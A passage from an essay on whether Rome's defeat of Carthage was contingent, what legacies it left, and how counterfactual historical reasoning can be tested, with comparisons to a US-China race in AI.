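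According to Livy, the cavalry commander Maharbal urged Hannibal to march on Rome at once and promised him a feast on the Capitol in five days. When Hannibal asked for time to think, Maharbal replied that Hannibal knew how to win a victory but not how to use it. Livy adds that people believed this day's delay had saved Rome. Plutarch tells nearly the same story in *Fabius Maximus* but gives the line to a man he calls Barca. Polybius, the earliest of the three writers, leaves the story out, so it may be a later invention.

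A march on Rome would probably have failed anyway. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, May 15, 2026*, the historian Bret Devereaux explains that Hannibal could have built rams, towers and ladders on the spot but would have struggled to feed his army. About a dozen walled Latin towns, all still loyal to Rome, held the region's grain and stood between Rome and Capua, the nearest major settlement on Hannibal's side. An army camped outside Rome for months would have had to send out foraging parties, which the towns' garrisons could have picked off. Meanwhile, the Romans would have raised another army behind Hannibal.

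Carthage had another chance in 207 BC, when Hannibal's brother Hasdrubal brought a second army over the Alps. Hasdrubal sent six horsemen south with a letter proposing where the brothers should meet. They rode almost the whole length of Italy, but took a wrong road near Tarentum, and the Romans captured them. The consul Gaius Claudius Nero, who was watching Hannibal in the south, then slipped away with about 7,000 picked men, joined the other consul in the north, and helped to destroy Hasdrubal's army at the river Metaurus. If the horsemen had taken the right road, the brothers might have combined their forces. But Rome had 23 legions in service that year, and Hannibal had failed for nearly a decade to turn his battlefield victories into control of Italy.

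The privately funded fleet of 242 BC may be a likelier turning point than either battle. If a few hundred rich men had refused to pay for more ships after Rome had lost so many, Carthage might have kept its hold on western Sicily and the sea around it. But Rome had built new fleets after earlier disasters and might have tried again a few years later.

The main argument against calling any of these episodes near misses is that Rome could replace its losses. Polybius counts more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry able to bear arms in the lists that Rome and its allies drew up in 225 BC, and says that Hannibal invaded Italy with fewer than 20,000 men. Most of the men in the Roman total were at home. Karwansaray Publishers' *The Battle of Telamon, 225 BC (part 1)* gives a figure of more than 253,000 for those Rome mobilized that year against a Gallic invasion.

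The economic historian Mark Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, uses a lower figure for the Roman army and still finds that Rome mobilized an extraordinary share of its people. Farming societies normally kept less than 1% of their people under arms, because soldiers ate food but grew none.

| State | Date | Population | Army | Share under arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qing China | 1700 | 150 million | 800,000 | 0.5% |
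| Roman Empire | AD 100 | 60 million | 360,000 | 0.6% |
| France | 1695 | 20 million | 400,000 | 2% |
| Prussia | 1750 | 3.75 million | 150,000 | 4% |
| Roman Republic | 225 BC | 3 million | 160,000 | 5.3% |
| Sweden | 1707 | 1.4 million | 120,000 | 8.5% |

Sweden couldn't sustain its military effort, and its power collapsed in the eighteenth century. The Roman Republic sustained a very high level of effort for several centuries and was at war in 291 of the 310 years from 410 to 101 BC. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, whose text Ellopos reproduces, estimated that Rome had at least 200,000 men in service even after Cannae.

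Many of these men came from Rome's allies in Italy. A defeated city supplied soldiers for Rome's later wars and shared in the gains, an arrangement Koyama compares to a criminal gang that compensates its victims by enrolling them in its next crimes. Hannibal's best hope was to break up this alliance, and after Cannae he won over Capua and much of the south. But most of the allies stayed with Rome, which a Washington Examiner review of Dexter Hoyos's *Mastering the West* calls "the decisive fact of Hannibal's war in Italy". Even so, in 209 BC twelve of the thirty Latin colonies declared that they had no more men or money to give. If the other eighteen had joined them, Rome might have had to negotiate.

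Rome also controlled the sea after the first war. In the second, Carthage had an active fleet but chose not to challenge the Roman navy directly, which made it hard to reinforce Hannibal.

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the Stanford historian Walter Scheidel looked systematically for moments when a minimal change to history could have stopped Rome, and found few. The best came in the late fourth century BC, before the first war with Carthage, when Alexander the Great could have turned his army west and upset the balance of power in Italy. From the third century on, Rome's resources made failure less and less likely. Scheidel considers Hannibal's invasion too, but calls it "unpromising". Koyama accepts this reading and describes Rome's rise as relatively overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and didn't depend on any one piece of luck. He points out that Hannibal tried and failed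 three times between 216 and 214 BC to capture Nola, which was much smaller than Rome.

Livy asked in an earlier book of *Ab urbe condita* what would have happened if Alexander had invaded Italy. He compared Alexander's 30,000 infantry and 4,000 cavalry with a Roman census of 250,000 and concluded that Rome would have won. Livy was a patriotic Roman and hardly a neutral judge, but his argument from manpower is much the same as the modern one.

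Eve MacDonald, who wrote a recent history of Carthage, credits the city with "enormous resources" but thinks Rome would probably have endured (Live Science, *The Romans were probably never going to go away*). Hannibal doesn't seem to have planned to destroy Rome. His treaty of 215 BC with Philip V of Macedon, which Polybius preserves, assumes that Rome would still exist after the war and might attack again. So a Carthaginian victory would probably have been a treaty that reduced Rome to one Italian power among several, and the Romans could have tried to reverse it. If, for illustration, Hannibal had a one-in-five chance of forcing such a peace and Rome then had an even chance of recovering, the chance of a lasting Carthaginian victory would have been one in ten.

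These judgements are informed guesses, since nobody can rerun the war. If Scheidel and Koyama are roughly right, though, Rome's defeat of Carthage may have had lasting effects but wasn't very contingent, which makes it more like the rise of farming than the bombing of Nagasaki.

### Languages, law and Christianity

A lasting Carthaginian victory, whatever its chances, would have changed the languages of western Europe. About 900 million people now speak Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, Romanian or another descendant of Latin as their first language. The journalist Andreas Kluth (2009), in *Our Roman world*, says we have no idea what the Americas would sound like if Hannibal had won. Carthaginians spoke Punic, a relative of Hebrew, but their empire consisted largely of ports and coastal territory. They might never have conquered inland Gaul, so Parisians might now speak a Celtic language.

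The effects of Rome's victory on language have also persisted unevenly. Punic outlived Carthage by more than 500 years, since Augustine, a bishop in North Africa, mentions country people who spoke it around AD 400. Latin became the language of the region's cities, and some of the most important early Christian writers, including Augustine, came from the region and wrote in Latin. Arabic gradually replaced Latin there after the Arab conquest of the seventh century. This effect of Rome's victory has therefore disappeared in Carthage's homeland, though it survives on the other side of the Mediterranean.

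In the 530s, the emperor Justinian's lawyers in Constantinople completed a great compilation of Roman law. Western Europe made little use of the main part, the Digest, for about five centuries, until scholars in Bologna began to teach from it around 1100. Their students carried it across the continent, and it shaped the French civil code of 1804 and the German code of 1900. Japan, which Rome never ruled, drew on both countries' law for the code it adopted in the 1890s. A model in which influence halves at fixed intervals doesn't fit this history, because the Digest's influence grew again after centuries of near-disuse. Still, the revival depended on people choosing to use an old book. England built a legal system with much less Roman law in it, and it is hard to find any great harm that resulted.

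Christianity began in a Roman province, and its missionaries travelled on Roman roads and shipping routes. Roman emperors first persecuted it, then favoured it from 312 and made it the state religion in 380. It now has more than two billion followers, and Scheidel thinks it was probably Rome's most influential legacy. But its rise depended on so many later accidents that we can't say how a Carthaginian victory would have affected it. Without Roman rule in Judaea, Pontius Pilate would not have governed there, and the crucifixion would not have happened as the Gospels describe it. Some other religion might have spread through a Mediterranean of competing states, or none might have spread so far.

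All three legacies fit Pólya's urn better than they fit the recovering province, since people adopted them largely because others already had. The government that beat Carthage did not last nearly as long. By 27 BC, less than 120 years after Rome destroyed Carthage, Augustus had turned the Republic into a monarchy.

### Measured traces of Roman rule

Economists have tried to measure the lasting effects of Roman rule. *Roman Roads to Prosperity* (2022), by Carl-Johan Dalgaard and colleagues, studies the roughly 80,000 km of main roads the Romans built. It divides the area of the empire at its greatest extent into a grid and finds that squares with more of these roads had more settlements in AD 500, and more modern roads and economic activity in the 2010s.

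The obvious objection is that the Romans built roads where the land was good and people already lived, so good land might explain both the old roads and the present wealth. Dalgaard and colleagues partly answer this with evidence from North Africa and the Middle East, where traders gave up wheeled vehicles for camels during the first millennium AD. Camels don't need paved roads, so people stopped maintaining the roads. In those regions the link between Roman roads and present prosperity is too weak to distinguish from zero. If good land were the whole explanation, the link should have survived there too. But those regions differ from the rest of the empire in many other ways, and Kelly's warning about neighbouring places applies here as it does to other studies of persistence.

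Fabian Wahl's *Does European Development Have Roman Roots?* (2017) compares places on either side of a sharper boundary, the line of Roman forts and walls called the Limes, which ran through what is now southern and western Germany. Wahl found that the formerly Roman side is brighter at night in satellite images, a common stand-in for economic activity. He attributes much of the difference to Roman roads, which encouraged towns to grow and later generations to build more roads beside them.

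In *Resetting the Urban Network* (2018), Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch asked whether Roman history has kept towns in the wrong places. Town life in Britain almost disappeared after Roman rule ended in the early fifth century, while many towns in Gaul survived as seats of bishops. When towns grew again in the Middle Ages, the French ones were much more likely to stand on Roman sites. Sixteen of France's twenty largest cities are still on or near the site of a Roman town, compared with two of Britain's twenty largest.

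The Romans had chosen many of their sites for access to roads, which suited an army. Medieval trade depended more on boats. Britain's new towns had better access to navigable water, while many French towns stayed where the Romans had put them. The effect lasted about 1,500 years and was probably harmful, at least while water transport was much cheaper than land transport. This also supports the idea that people stay in a poor location when everyone else is already there. Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that the same kind of lock-in had happened with keyboards.

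None of these studies measures the effect of Rome's victory over Carthage. They compare areas with more and less Roman influence, but Carthage might have built its own roads and towns if it had won. They also concern modest differences in which parts of Europe and its neighbours are prosperous. Scheidel makes the much larger claim that the Roman Empire's disappearance helped make the whole modern world rich.

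### Why Rome's fall may have mattered more than its victory

At its height, Rome ruled more than 80% of Europe's population. Scheidel estimates that no later power ever ruled more than about 20%. In China, the Han empire collapsed in the third century AD, but the Sui dynasty reunified the country in the sixth, and later dynasties reunified it again after each breakdown. Scheidel calls this contrast the First Great Divergence. He argues that it was the most important precondition for the second, in which north-western Europe pulled away from the rest of the world in wealth and power during the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

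He first asks why nobody rebuilt the empire, examining seven occasions between the sixth century and the early nineteenth when someone might have, including Justinian's reconquest of Italy, the Arab and Mongol invasions, and the wars of the Habsburgs and Napoleon. He concludes that in every case no minimal rewrite of history would have produced a lasting empire on the Roman scale. One reason was that western rulers had lost the Roman system of taxing land, so they couldn't pay for large armies. Another was distance from the Eurasian steppe. The single great threat of mounted nomads on China's northern frontier encouraged its farmers to pool their resources under one ruler, but western Europe was mostly too far away to feel the same pressure.

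The second part of the argument links political division to growth. Kings who could not collect taxes at will had to bargain with nobles, towns and the Church, and some of these negotiations developed into parliaments. Writers whose ideas offended one ruler could move to the territory of another. States in constant competition copied each other's guns, ships and methods of finance. In the early fifteenth century the Ming court in China sent huge fleets across the Indian Ocean, then stopped when politics at court changed, and nobody else in China could continue the voyages. Columbus, by contrast, could try Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down.

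If this is right, Rome's most valuable contribution was, as Scheidel puts it, "to go away for good", an outcome that no senator who voted to destroy Carthage intended.

But the thesis doesn't imply that Rome's victory caused modern growth. Scheidel thinks that geography made Europe an unlikely place for a large empire and that Rome was the exception. If Carthage had won, Europe might have stayed divided and reached modern growth anyway, perhaps sooner. Rome's victory was necessary only if growth also depended on something Rome left behind.

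Shared culture is the best candidate. Latin and the Church let scholars in Kraków, Bologna and Oxford read one another. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whose work Koyama discusses, argues that Europe's scientific culture needed both cultural unity and political division. Scheidel agrees that the Roman inheritance helped people, goods and ideas to cross borders. But he gives Christianity little credit for keeping Europe divided. The Christian Century quotes him calling the case that it was critical to this division "extremely weak", and reports that he concedes Europe would probably have broken up further and faster without the Church. He raises the possibility of a Europe with no Roman past, but warns that it leads towards "runaway conjecture".

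Koyama finds Scheidel's emphasis on division fairly persuasive, but complains that nobody can yet say "how much it mattered". Division plausibly contributed to dozens of developments in medieval and early modern Europe, and was perhaps essential to only a few of them. Koyama also thinks Scheidel treats India and the Middle East too briefly. Historians of the rival California school date the divergence to the late eighteenth century, and one of them, Kenneth Pomeranz, stresses the land and resources that Europe took from its colonies. Scheidel answers that competition between states drove Europeans overseas in the first place. He answers most rival explanations similarly, arguing that the causes they cite also depended on division. This may be correct, but his theory is hard to test if it can treat every rival cause as a result of division.

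Peter Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, agrees with Scheidel about competition and the steppe, and adds that all but one of China's unifications began in the north or north-west. He is less convinced that the division of power within each state, between kings, nobles, cities and the Church, did much for Europe's development. He also notes that the contrast with China is less stark than people often claim. Charlemagne, Napoleon and Hitler each brought large parts of Europe under one government, and China spent about three centuries divided after the Han.

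Turchin's other examples, southern India and mainland South-East Asia, were also sheltered from the steppe and lacked a regular succession of huge empires, yet neither industrialized first. Political division therefore can't have been enough by itself to cause industrialization. This doesn't refute Scheidel, who calls division a precondition rather than a complete cause, but it gives coal, colonies, science and luck a larger possible role.

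Turchin also thinks that counterfactuals need explicit mathematical models. Bennett, in *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories*, describes a model that reproduces the rise of several ancient empires, including Rome's, from farming, military technology and pressure from nomads. Even with better models, it would be difficult to isolate the factor that made Europe, China or the Middle East diverge, because the three influenced one another throughout, as Jacobin's *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* (2021) points out.

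It is also unclear whether the effect was good or bad. Rome's victory may have given Europe the common culture that made the Industrial Revolution possible, or it may have imposed several centuries of technological stagnation on a region that would otherwise have done better. Even knowing what happened afterwards, historians can't choose between these possibilities with much confidence, which supports Thorstad's doubts about judging events over such long periods.

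### How far the comparison with AI holds

In 264 BC Carthage was far ahead of Rome at sea, but Rome copied its ships within a few years and won the war because it could keep replacing its losses. If AI techniques spread as easily, the resources each side can keep committing, such as chips, electricity and skilled people, will predict the outcome better than an early technical lead. The United States currently has the advantage in these resources, at least in computing power.

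Rome's advantage also compounded, because each city it conquered in Italy supplied soldiers for the next war. Amodei expects something similar when each generation of AI helps design the next. Rome's process took generations, though, and Carthage had time to recover from its first defeat and invade Italy. Aschenbrenner has in mind a lead of one to three years that is equivalent to a century's lead, and a follower that far behind might not have time to recover as Carthage did.

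The fate of the Republic should worry anyone who wants a democracy to win so that democracy will last. The Roman historian Sallust, who lived through the Republic's final decades, thought that destroying Carthage had helped to ruin the Republic. He wrote that Romans restrained their ambition and greed while they feared a powerful enemy, and turned on each other once it was gone. Modern historians give more weight to the strains of governing an empire and to generals whose soldiers were loyal to them personally. On either account, winning didn't protect Rome's institutions and may have helped to destroy them.

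The ancient case is also a poor match because Rome and Carthage had fairly similar governments. Both were republics in which rich families competed for annual offices, and Polybius thought their constitutions alike enough to compare in detail. Both owned slaves and ruled subject peoples. Which state won had large effects on language and religion, but the contest wasn't between democracy and one-party rule, so the Punic Wars can't show how long a difference of that kind would last.

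The Romans could also destroy Carthage without risking their own city, whereas the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. And the Punic Wars left most of the world unaffected. In 221 BC, three years before Hannibal set out for Italy, the state of Qin completed the first unification of China, where who ruled Sicily made almost no difference for centuries afterwards. Much of what later changed Europe, including paper, gunpowder and the numerals we use, came from places the wars had hardly touched. If one state's AI came to dominate the whole world, no outside societies would remain to develop differently and later influence or overthrow the winner's order.

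Roman rule in the west failed partly because it depended on people. Emperors needed soldiers who would fight and landowners who would pay taxes, and in the fifth century they ran short of both. If Aschenbrenner is right that machines would end this dependence, the Roman Empire's lifespan is a poor guide to how long a government with AI would last.

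## What counterfactual reasoning about history can show

Judging what Rome's victory changed requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some event had gone differently. Claims about the AI race have the same form, but the event has not happened yet. Levy (2015) points out in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* that working out the results of a changed past raises the same problems as forecasting. Nobody can observe the world in which Carthage won, but some counterfactuals are much better than others.

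### Tests for a "what if"

A good counterfactual starts from a small change that could easily have happened. This is the minimal-rewrite rule, an idea that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. Levy's example is the American election of 2000, in which a few hundred more votes in Florida would have made Al Gore president without any other change to the country. The claim that a democratic Soviet Union would have prevented the Cold War breaks this rule, because whatever made the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could credit the peace to democracy.

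The rule limits only the starting change, not its effects, which may be enormous or nonexistent. The political scientist Frank Harvey studied the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers and concluded that Gore, as president, would probably have invaded Iraq too.

The imagined change must also be consistent with everything the story holds fixed, a requirement that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because people would have had more reason to invent the car early. Jon Elster objected that anyone who could build a car could also have built a railway.

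*What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) gives a subtler example. If Richard Nixon had beaten John F. Kennedy in 1960, he might well have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But a president that hawkish would probably have sent American troops to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, the Soviet Union would have had no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

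"If China gets there first" can fail in the same way, because it leaves out how China got there. A China that had stolen an American model might still be short of chips. A China that had overtaken the United States with its own chip industry would be much stronger than it is today. And if the United States had paused after a disaster, China would lead at a time when people were already frightened of AI. The long-run results could differ a good deal, so a forecaster should say which case they mean.

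Finally, a careful historian looks for second-order counterfactuals, later events that would have pushed altered history back towards its actual course. Lebow cites Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker's work on the Spanish Armada of 1588. They think better weather or communication might have let Spain land an army in England, and that this army would almost certainly have conquered the country. But Philip II's successor was much less capable and would have inherited an overstretched empire, so they expect the English would soon have driven the Spanish out.

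Curchin reaches a similar conclusion about the Roman emperor Augustus in *Virtual Ancient History*. Augustus nearly died of an illness in 25 BC. Curchin thinks that if Augustus had died, his colleague Agrippa would have ruled until 12 BC, and Augustus's widow Livia would then have installed her son Tiberius, who did in fact become the next emperor. Rome might have lost Augustus's laws on marriage and the family, but it would still have been a monarchy.

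Second-order effects are hardest to judge when people act on their own forecasts. Lebow argues that if the assassin had missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, Europe might have escaped the First World War. On this account, Russia would have grown so strong by 1917 that Germany would have had to give up its plans for a quick offensive, and a cautious Germany would have been less likely to start a war. Levy replies that German leaders foresaw Russia's growth and feared it, so they would have had a strong motive to fight before 1917. Similarly, a state that expects its rival to gain a permanent lead in AI may act before that happens.

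### *Unmaking the West*

The most ambitious use of these tests is *Unmaking the West* (Tetlock, Lebow and Parker, 2006), a collection of essays on whether Europe's rise to world power could have failed. The book opens with an imaginary panel of historians in a world where China colonized the other continents and industrialized first. One of the panel's more far-fetched ideas is that the Great Khan's armies might have turned back just before conquering Europe, but the panel decides that even this couldn't have prevented China's rise.

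The contributors had to ask how little needed to change, how far ahead they could sensibly trace the results, and whether the exercise had altered the views they started with. Their subject made this difficult, because a historian who wants to "unmake" the West has to rule out every form that Western dominance could have taken. For example, a different result in one battle might have prevented the British Empire, but France or the Netherlands might then have built a similar one.

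Two contributors reached very different conclusions about what would have followed a Persian victory at Salamis in 480 BC. Victor Davis Hanson thinks it could have ended Western civilization before it had properly begun. Barry Strauss imagines a West with Persian and Germanic foundations that eventually resembled the real one in most respects.

Together, the essays suggest that a historian can easily find changes before about 1500 that would have stopped the West from rising. By the eighteenth century, the historian has to alter several events at once to prevent its rise. After 1800, preventing it is almost impossible, although Western dominance could have been kinder or crueller than it was.

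This pattern is plausible, but it partly follows from the method. An early change has more centuries to grow, and less evidence survives from early periods to contradict a story about them. The editors also chose topics partly according to which scholars they could recruit, and they say that their turning points are neither random nor representative. The pattern also doesn't settle the case of Carthage, because early history as a whole may have been easy to redirect even if Scheidel is right that Rome's victory was not.

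### The arithmetic of long stories

A story about the far future or a distant alternative past has many steps, and the story is right only if every step is. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story is about 11% likely (0.8¹⁰). For the whole story to be 50% likely, each step would have to be about 93% likely.

Lebow illustrates this with a fantasy in which Mozart lives to old age and develops a new style, other artists follow him, Romanticism becomes less important, politics changes as a result, and Europe avoids both world wars. If each step has an even chance, a chain of five steps has about a 3% chance of happening in full, and a chain of eight has about a 0.4% chance.

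The low probability of one particular alternative doesn't show that actual history was inevitable. When Mozart died in 1791, the path that history actually took to the present was also wildly improbable. Any one alternative can be unlikely even if the world would very probably have been different in some way. Lebow therefore asks historians to say whether they are predicting one specific world, a group of worlds that share some feature, or any world other than ours.

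The multiplication also leaves out other routes to the same end. Suppose that whenever the ten-step story fails at some step, there is still a 30% chance of reaching its conclusion another way. The probability of the conclusion is then about 38%, not 11%. For example, it may be quite likely that a Chinese lead in AI would leave the world less free in 2100, even if every detailed scenario in which this happens is unlikely.

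### The case against counterfactual history

Many historians think counterfactual history is worthless. E. H. Carr called counterfactuals parlour games, and Michael Oakeshott thought that asking what might have happened was a rejection of history, not a doubtful branch of it. *Whither 'What If' History?* (Rosenfeld 2014) sums up the more recent critique by Richard Evans, a historian of Germany, as "plausibility, politicization, and popularity".

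Evans has good reasons for his suspicion. Historians have rules for handling evidence, but an event that never happened left no documents to apply them to. Writers also tend to imagine the past they would have liked. In *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, a review of Evans's book *Altered Pasts*, Sunstein gives the example of the historian John Charmley, who imagined Britain making peace with Hitler and keeping its empire while Germany and the Soviet Union destroyed each other. Evans thinks Germany would more likely have attacked Britain anyway, with a better chance of winning.

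As Sunstein points out, this reply is itself a counterfactual. Historians can't avoid counterfactuals, because saying that one thing caused another usually implies something about what would have happened without the first. Evans calls the violence of the storm troopers the key factor in the Nazis' rise, which implies that without it they might not have come to power. In a class that Edge (2015) transcribed, the psychologist Philip Tetlock used Fogel's railways to make the same point, since anyone who wants to know how much railways contributed to growth has to estimate growth without them.

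The sceptics are wrong to treat counterfactuals as optional, but their argument against long-range counterfactuals is much stronger. Evans objects that these skip too many steps between cause and effect, and even defenders of the method largely agree. Levy quotes the historian Ian Kershaw's advice to stick to "short-range counterfactuals".

Lebow says his tests can weed out bad counterfactuals but can't validate good ones, and he values the exercise mainly because it opens people's minds. That is a reasonable defence of using the method in a university seminar, but it is less help to a government deciding whether to take risks to win a race.

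### How experts judge near misses

The people best qualified to make these judgements also make predictable errors. In experiments about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, reported in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked professional observers of world politics when some kind of peaceful outcome became inevitable, and when every more violent outcome became impossible. The two questions are equivalent, since the crisis had to end either peacefully or more violently. But the experts saw substantially more contingency when they thought about the violent outcomes.

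The experiments also tested "unpacking", which means dividing a broad possibility into specific ones. Experts estimated the probability of six kinds of violent ending, which differed in details such as whether the fighting stayed in Cuba and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The six probabilities added up to considerably more than the probability experts gave to violence as a whole.

Suppose an expert gives peace an 80% chance and violence 20%. Asked about six kinds of violence, the expert gives each one 6%, because each seems possible when described in detail. The six add up to 36%, which brings the total for peace and violence to 116%.

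Unpacking an outcome into specific scenarios can correct a failure of imagination, but it can also make people see risks that aren't there. Tetlock and Lebow warn that experts who put a lot of effort into exploring alternative worlds may assign too much probability to too many of them. A policy paper with a dozen vivid scenarios of Chinese victory, or of an American AI disaster, could have this effect on its readers.

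Prior beliefs pull experts in the other direction. Tetlock and Lebow found that experts who were strongly committed to a general law of politics and liked definite answers tended to reject near misses that contradicted the law. For instance, someone who is sure that nuclear weapons keep the peace has a reason to deny that the Cuban crisis nearly ended in war.

Tetlock (1998) called this the "I was not almost wrong" defence and found that experts also use its opposite. When their forecasts failed, they readily accepted that history had nearly gone the other way, so that they had been "almost right". An expert who had predicted that hardliners would hold the Soviet Union together could point out that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded.

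Tetlock and colleagues also report surveys in which historians on the right were more likely to think that Western dominance had been coming for centuries, because the West had better institutions. Those on the left were more likely to call it a fluke that different weather or one early death could have prevented. The historians knew much the same facts, so their politics probably influenced how contingent Western dominance looked to them.

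Hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how likely a known outcome was. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, but gave different groups different endings. Each group thought its own ending had been more likely from the start. Students who weren't told the result put the chance of a British victory at about a third, while those told that the British had won put it at more than half.

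We should be a little suspicious of the view that Rome was bound to beat Carthage. The evidence about Roman manpower is strong, but if Carthage had won, historians would no doubt have found deep causes for its victory in its wealth and navy.

People also choose analogies that support their views. In 1965, when American officials debated sending large forces to Vietnam, supporters cited Korea, where intervention had saved the South. The diplomat George Ball, who opposed the plan, cited France's defeat in Vietnam eleven years earlier. Similarly, Aschenbrenner compares AI with the weapons of the 1991 Gulf War, while a critic can cite the short American monopoly on the atomic bomb.

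The Punic Wars are also a selective example, because they are famous for the loser's disappearance. Rome also fought the Parthian and Persian empires on and off for nearly seven centuries, and neither side destroyed the other. A fairer method would first define a type of rivalry, list every known case, and then count how often the winner achieved lasting supremacy.

### Processes that somebody can rerun

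In a few fields, researchers can run the same process many times and see how much the results vary. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with the Music Lab, a website they built for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers assigned some visitors to a version of the site that gave no information about other people's choices, and divided the rest among eight "worlds" that showed how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Download counts started at zero in every world, so the experiment amounted to eight runs of the same history.

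Salganik and his colleagues found that when people could see what others had chosen, the songs' success was more unequal and each song's share of downloads varied more between worlds. Both increased further when the site ranked the songs by popularity. One song came 26th among the visitors who chose independently, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. Quality still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

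In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity figures partway through, so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs the false popularity partly became real, but the very best songs gradually recovered. The researchers could observe this recovery, a second-order effect, as it happened.

The Music Lab shows that imitation can make success depend on luck, as in Pólya's urn. This is relevant to which AI models or technical standards the world adopts. We can learn little from the experiment about conquest or repression, because downloads were free and no song could prevent people from listening to another.

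Richard Lenski's experiment with bacteria has run for far more generations than any human society. In 1988 he started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor and fed each the same small amount of glucose every day. By generation 50,000, the bacteria in all twelve had larger cells and grew on average about 70% faster than the ancestor, so much of their evolution was repeatable.

But after about 31,500 generations, only one population began to consume citrate, a chemical in the liquid that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Lenski's team had frozen samples along the way, so Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski could restart this population from different points in its past. They reported in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation* (2008) that the ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier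 mutation, with no obvious connection to citrate, seems to have made it possible.

Other microbiologists disputed how special this was. Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues (2016) got *E. coli* to use citrate within about 100 generations by growing the bacteria in conditions that strongly favored it. An innovation can therefore be a rare accident in one environment and almost routine in another, so we can judge how contingent it was only after specifying the conditions. The comparison with states is loose because states copy, trade with and attack one another, while the twelve populations never met.

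Assassination attempts are closer to politics. Whether a bullet kills a leader or just misses is largely a matter of luck, so countries where an attempt failed can show roughly what would have happened in countries where one succeeded. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2009) makes this comparison using 298 attempts since 1875, of which 59 killed the leader. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after the assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt. This is better evidence that individual leaders matter than any single "what if", though it covers effects over years rather than centuries.

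Bennett built a computer model to reproduce the rise of ancient empires from 1500 BC to AD 1500, and he can change its starting conditions. In one run he moved the earliest farming states from the Nile, Mesopotamia and the Yellow River to the Ganges and the Mekong. Very large empires west of Persia arose about 600 years late, and China's first empire grew from the south. No great empire arose in Persia, because many evenly matched small states already filled the region and each quickly copied its neighbours' weapons.

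These results depend entirely on the model's rules. The model represents states by their land, people and armies, but not their laws, religions or forms of government, so it can't distinguish a Roman Mediterranean from a Carthaginian one of the same size. Bennett told a reader that it also leaves out epidemics, and that it wouldn't be useful for studying the period after 1500, when new weapons, industry and finance changed how states rose and fell. Transformative AI would change this at least as much. The results of simulating it would mostly reflect the designer's assumptions about how quickly rivals can copy the leader.

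### Christianity, Confucius and the Mohists

*Long-Term Influence and Movement Growth*, a summary of two short studies for the Forethought Foundation, assesses how far the Roman emperor Constantine's conversion in 312 explains the triumph of Christianity. It concludes that Christianity would probably have become dominant without him. The example shows how careful study can change a judgement about contingency, since at first one man's decision seems to have changed the religion of Europe.

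The sociologist Rodney Stark's estimates show why this is plausible. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that Stark started with estimates of 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and about 6 million in 300, roughly a tenth of the empire's people. Steady growth of 40% per decade would produce that increase, since 1,000 × 1.4²⁶ is about 6.3 million. At the same rate, there would have been 34 million Christians by 350, more than half of the population. On this view, Constantine may have joined a movement that would have reached a majority without him.

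But both of Stark's figures are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to the growth rate. At 30% per decade, there would have been fewer than a million Christians in 300. Growth would also have slowed as the supply of potential converts ran out.

A second-order objection is that a hostile emperor might have stopped Christianity's growth. In the seventeenth century, Japan's rulers almost eliminated a Christian community of perhaps 300,000 people. But Roman persecution had already failed by 311, when the emperor Galerius ended it, a year before Constantine's conversion. This suggests, but does not prove, that later persecution would also have failed.

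Even if Christianity would have become dominant without Constantine, its creed and its relationship to the government may have depended on him. He called the Council of Nicaea in 325, which tried to settle a dispute about whether Christ was fully divine, and he brought the Church much closer to the state.

The other study concerns Confucianism's victory over Mohism, a rival Chinese school that began in the fifth century BC. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Mohists believed that moral questions had objective answers and that discussion could persuade people to act on them. They urged people to care for everyone impartially, and they condemned expensive rituals as wasteful. These views didn't appeal to most rulers, and the school faded away after China's unification in 221 BC. In 136 BC Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty established official posts for teachers of the Confucian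 classics.

A counterfactual in which Emperor Wu chose the Mohists instead of the Confucians fails the minimal-rewrite test, because hardly any Mohists were left by his time. A historian would have to begin much earlier, with a different kind of Mohism or ruler, and either change would have altered much else.

The two studies argue that movements are more likely to die from failing to adapt than from adapting too much, but acknowledge that adapting means giving up some of the original values. Han Confucianism, for example, absorbed ideas about the cosmos and methods of government that Confucius had never taught. The name and texts of a winning school can therefore last much longer than its founders' aims. The same could happen after an American or Chinese victory in AI.

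Both studies were brief, about 16 hours of work each, and the writer calls the findings initial. The more general conclusion was that it is hard to say with much confidence that any specific event changed the course of history.

### Whether anyone could have known beforehand

All the methods above address whether an outcome would have been different. Supporting premise 4 also requires evidence that people can tell beforehand which outcome would be better.

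Lebow repeats an example in which the first settler on a stretch of the American plains wakes to a beautiful morning, takes it as a sign and stays, and a city grows up there. The weather that morning determined where the city would stand, but nobody could have predicted this, and no historian could discover it a century later.

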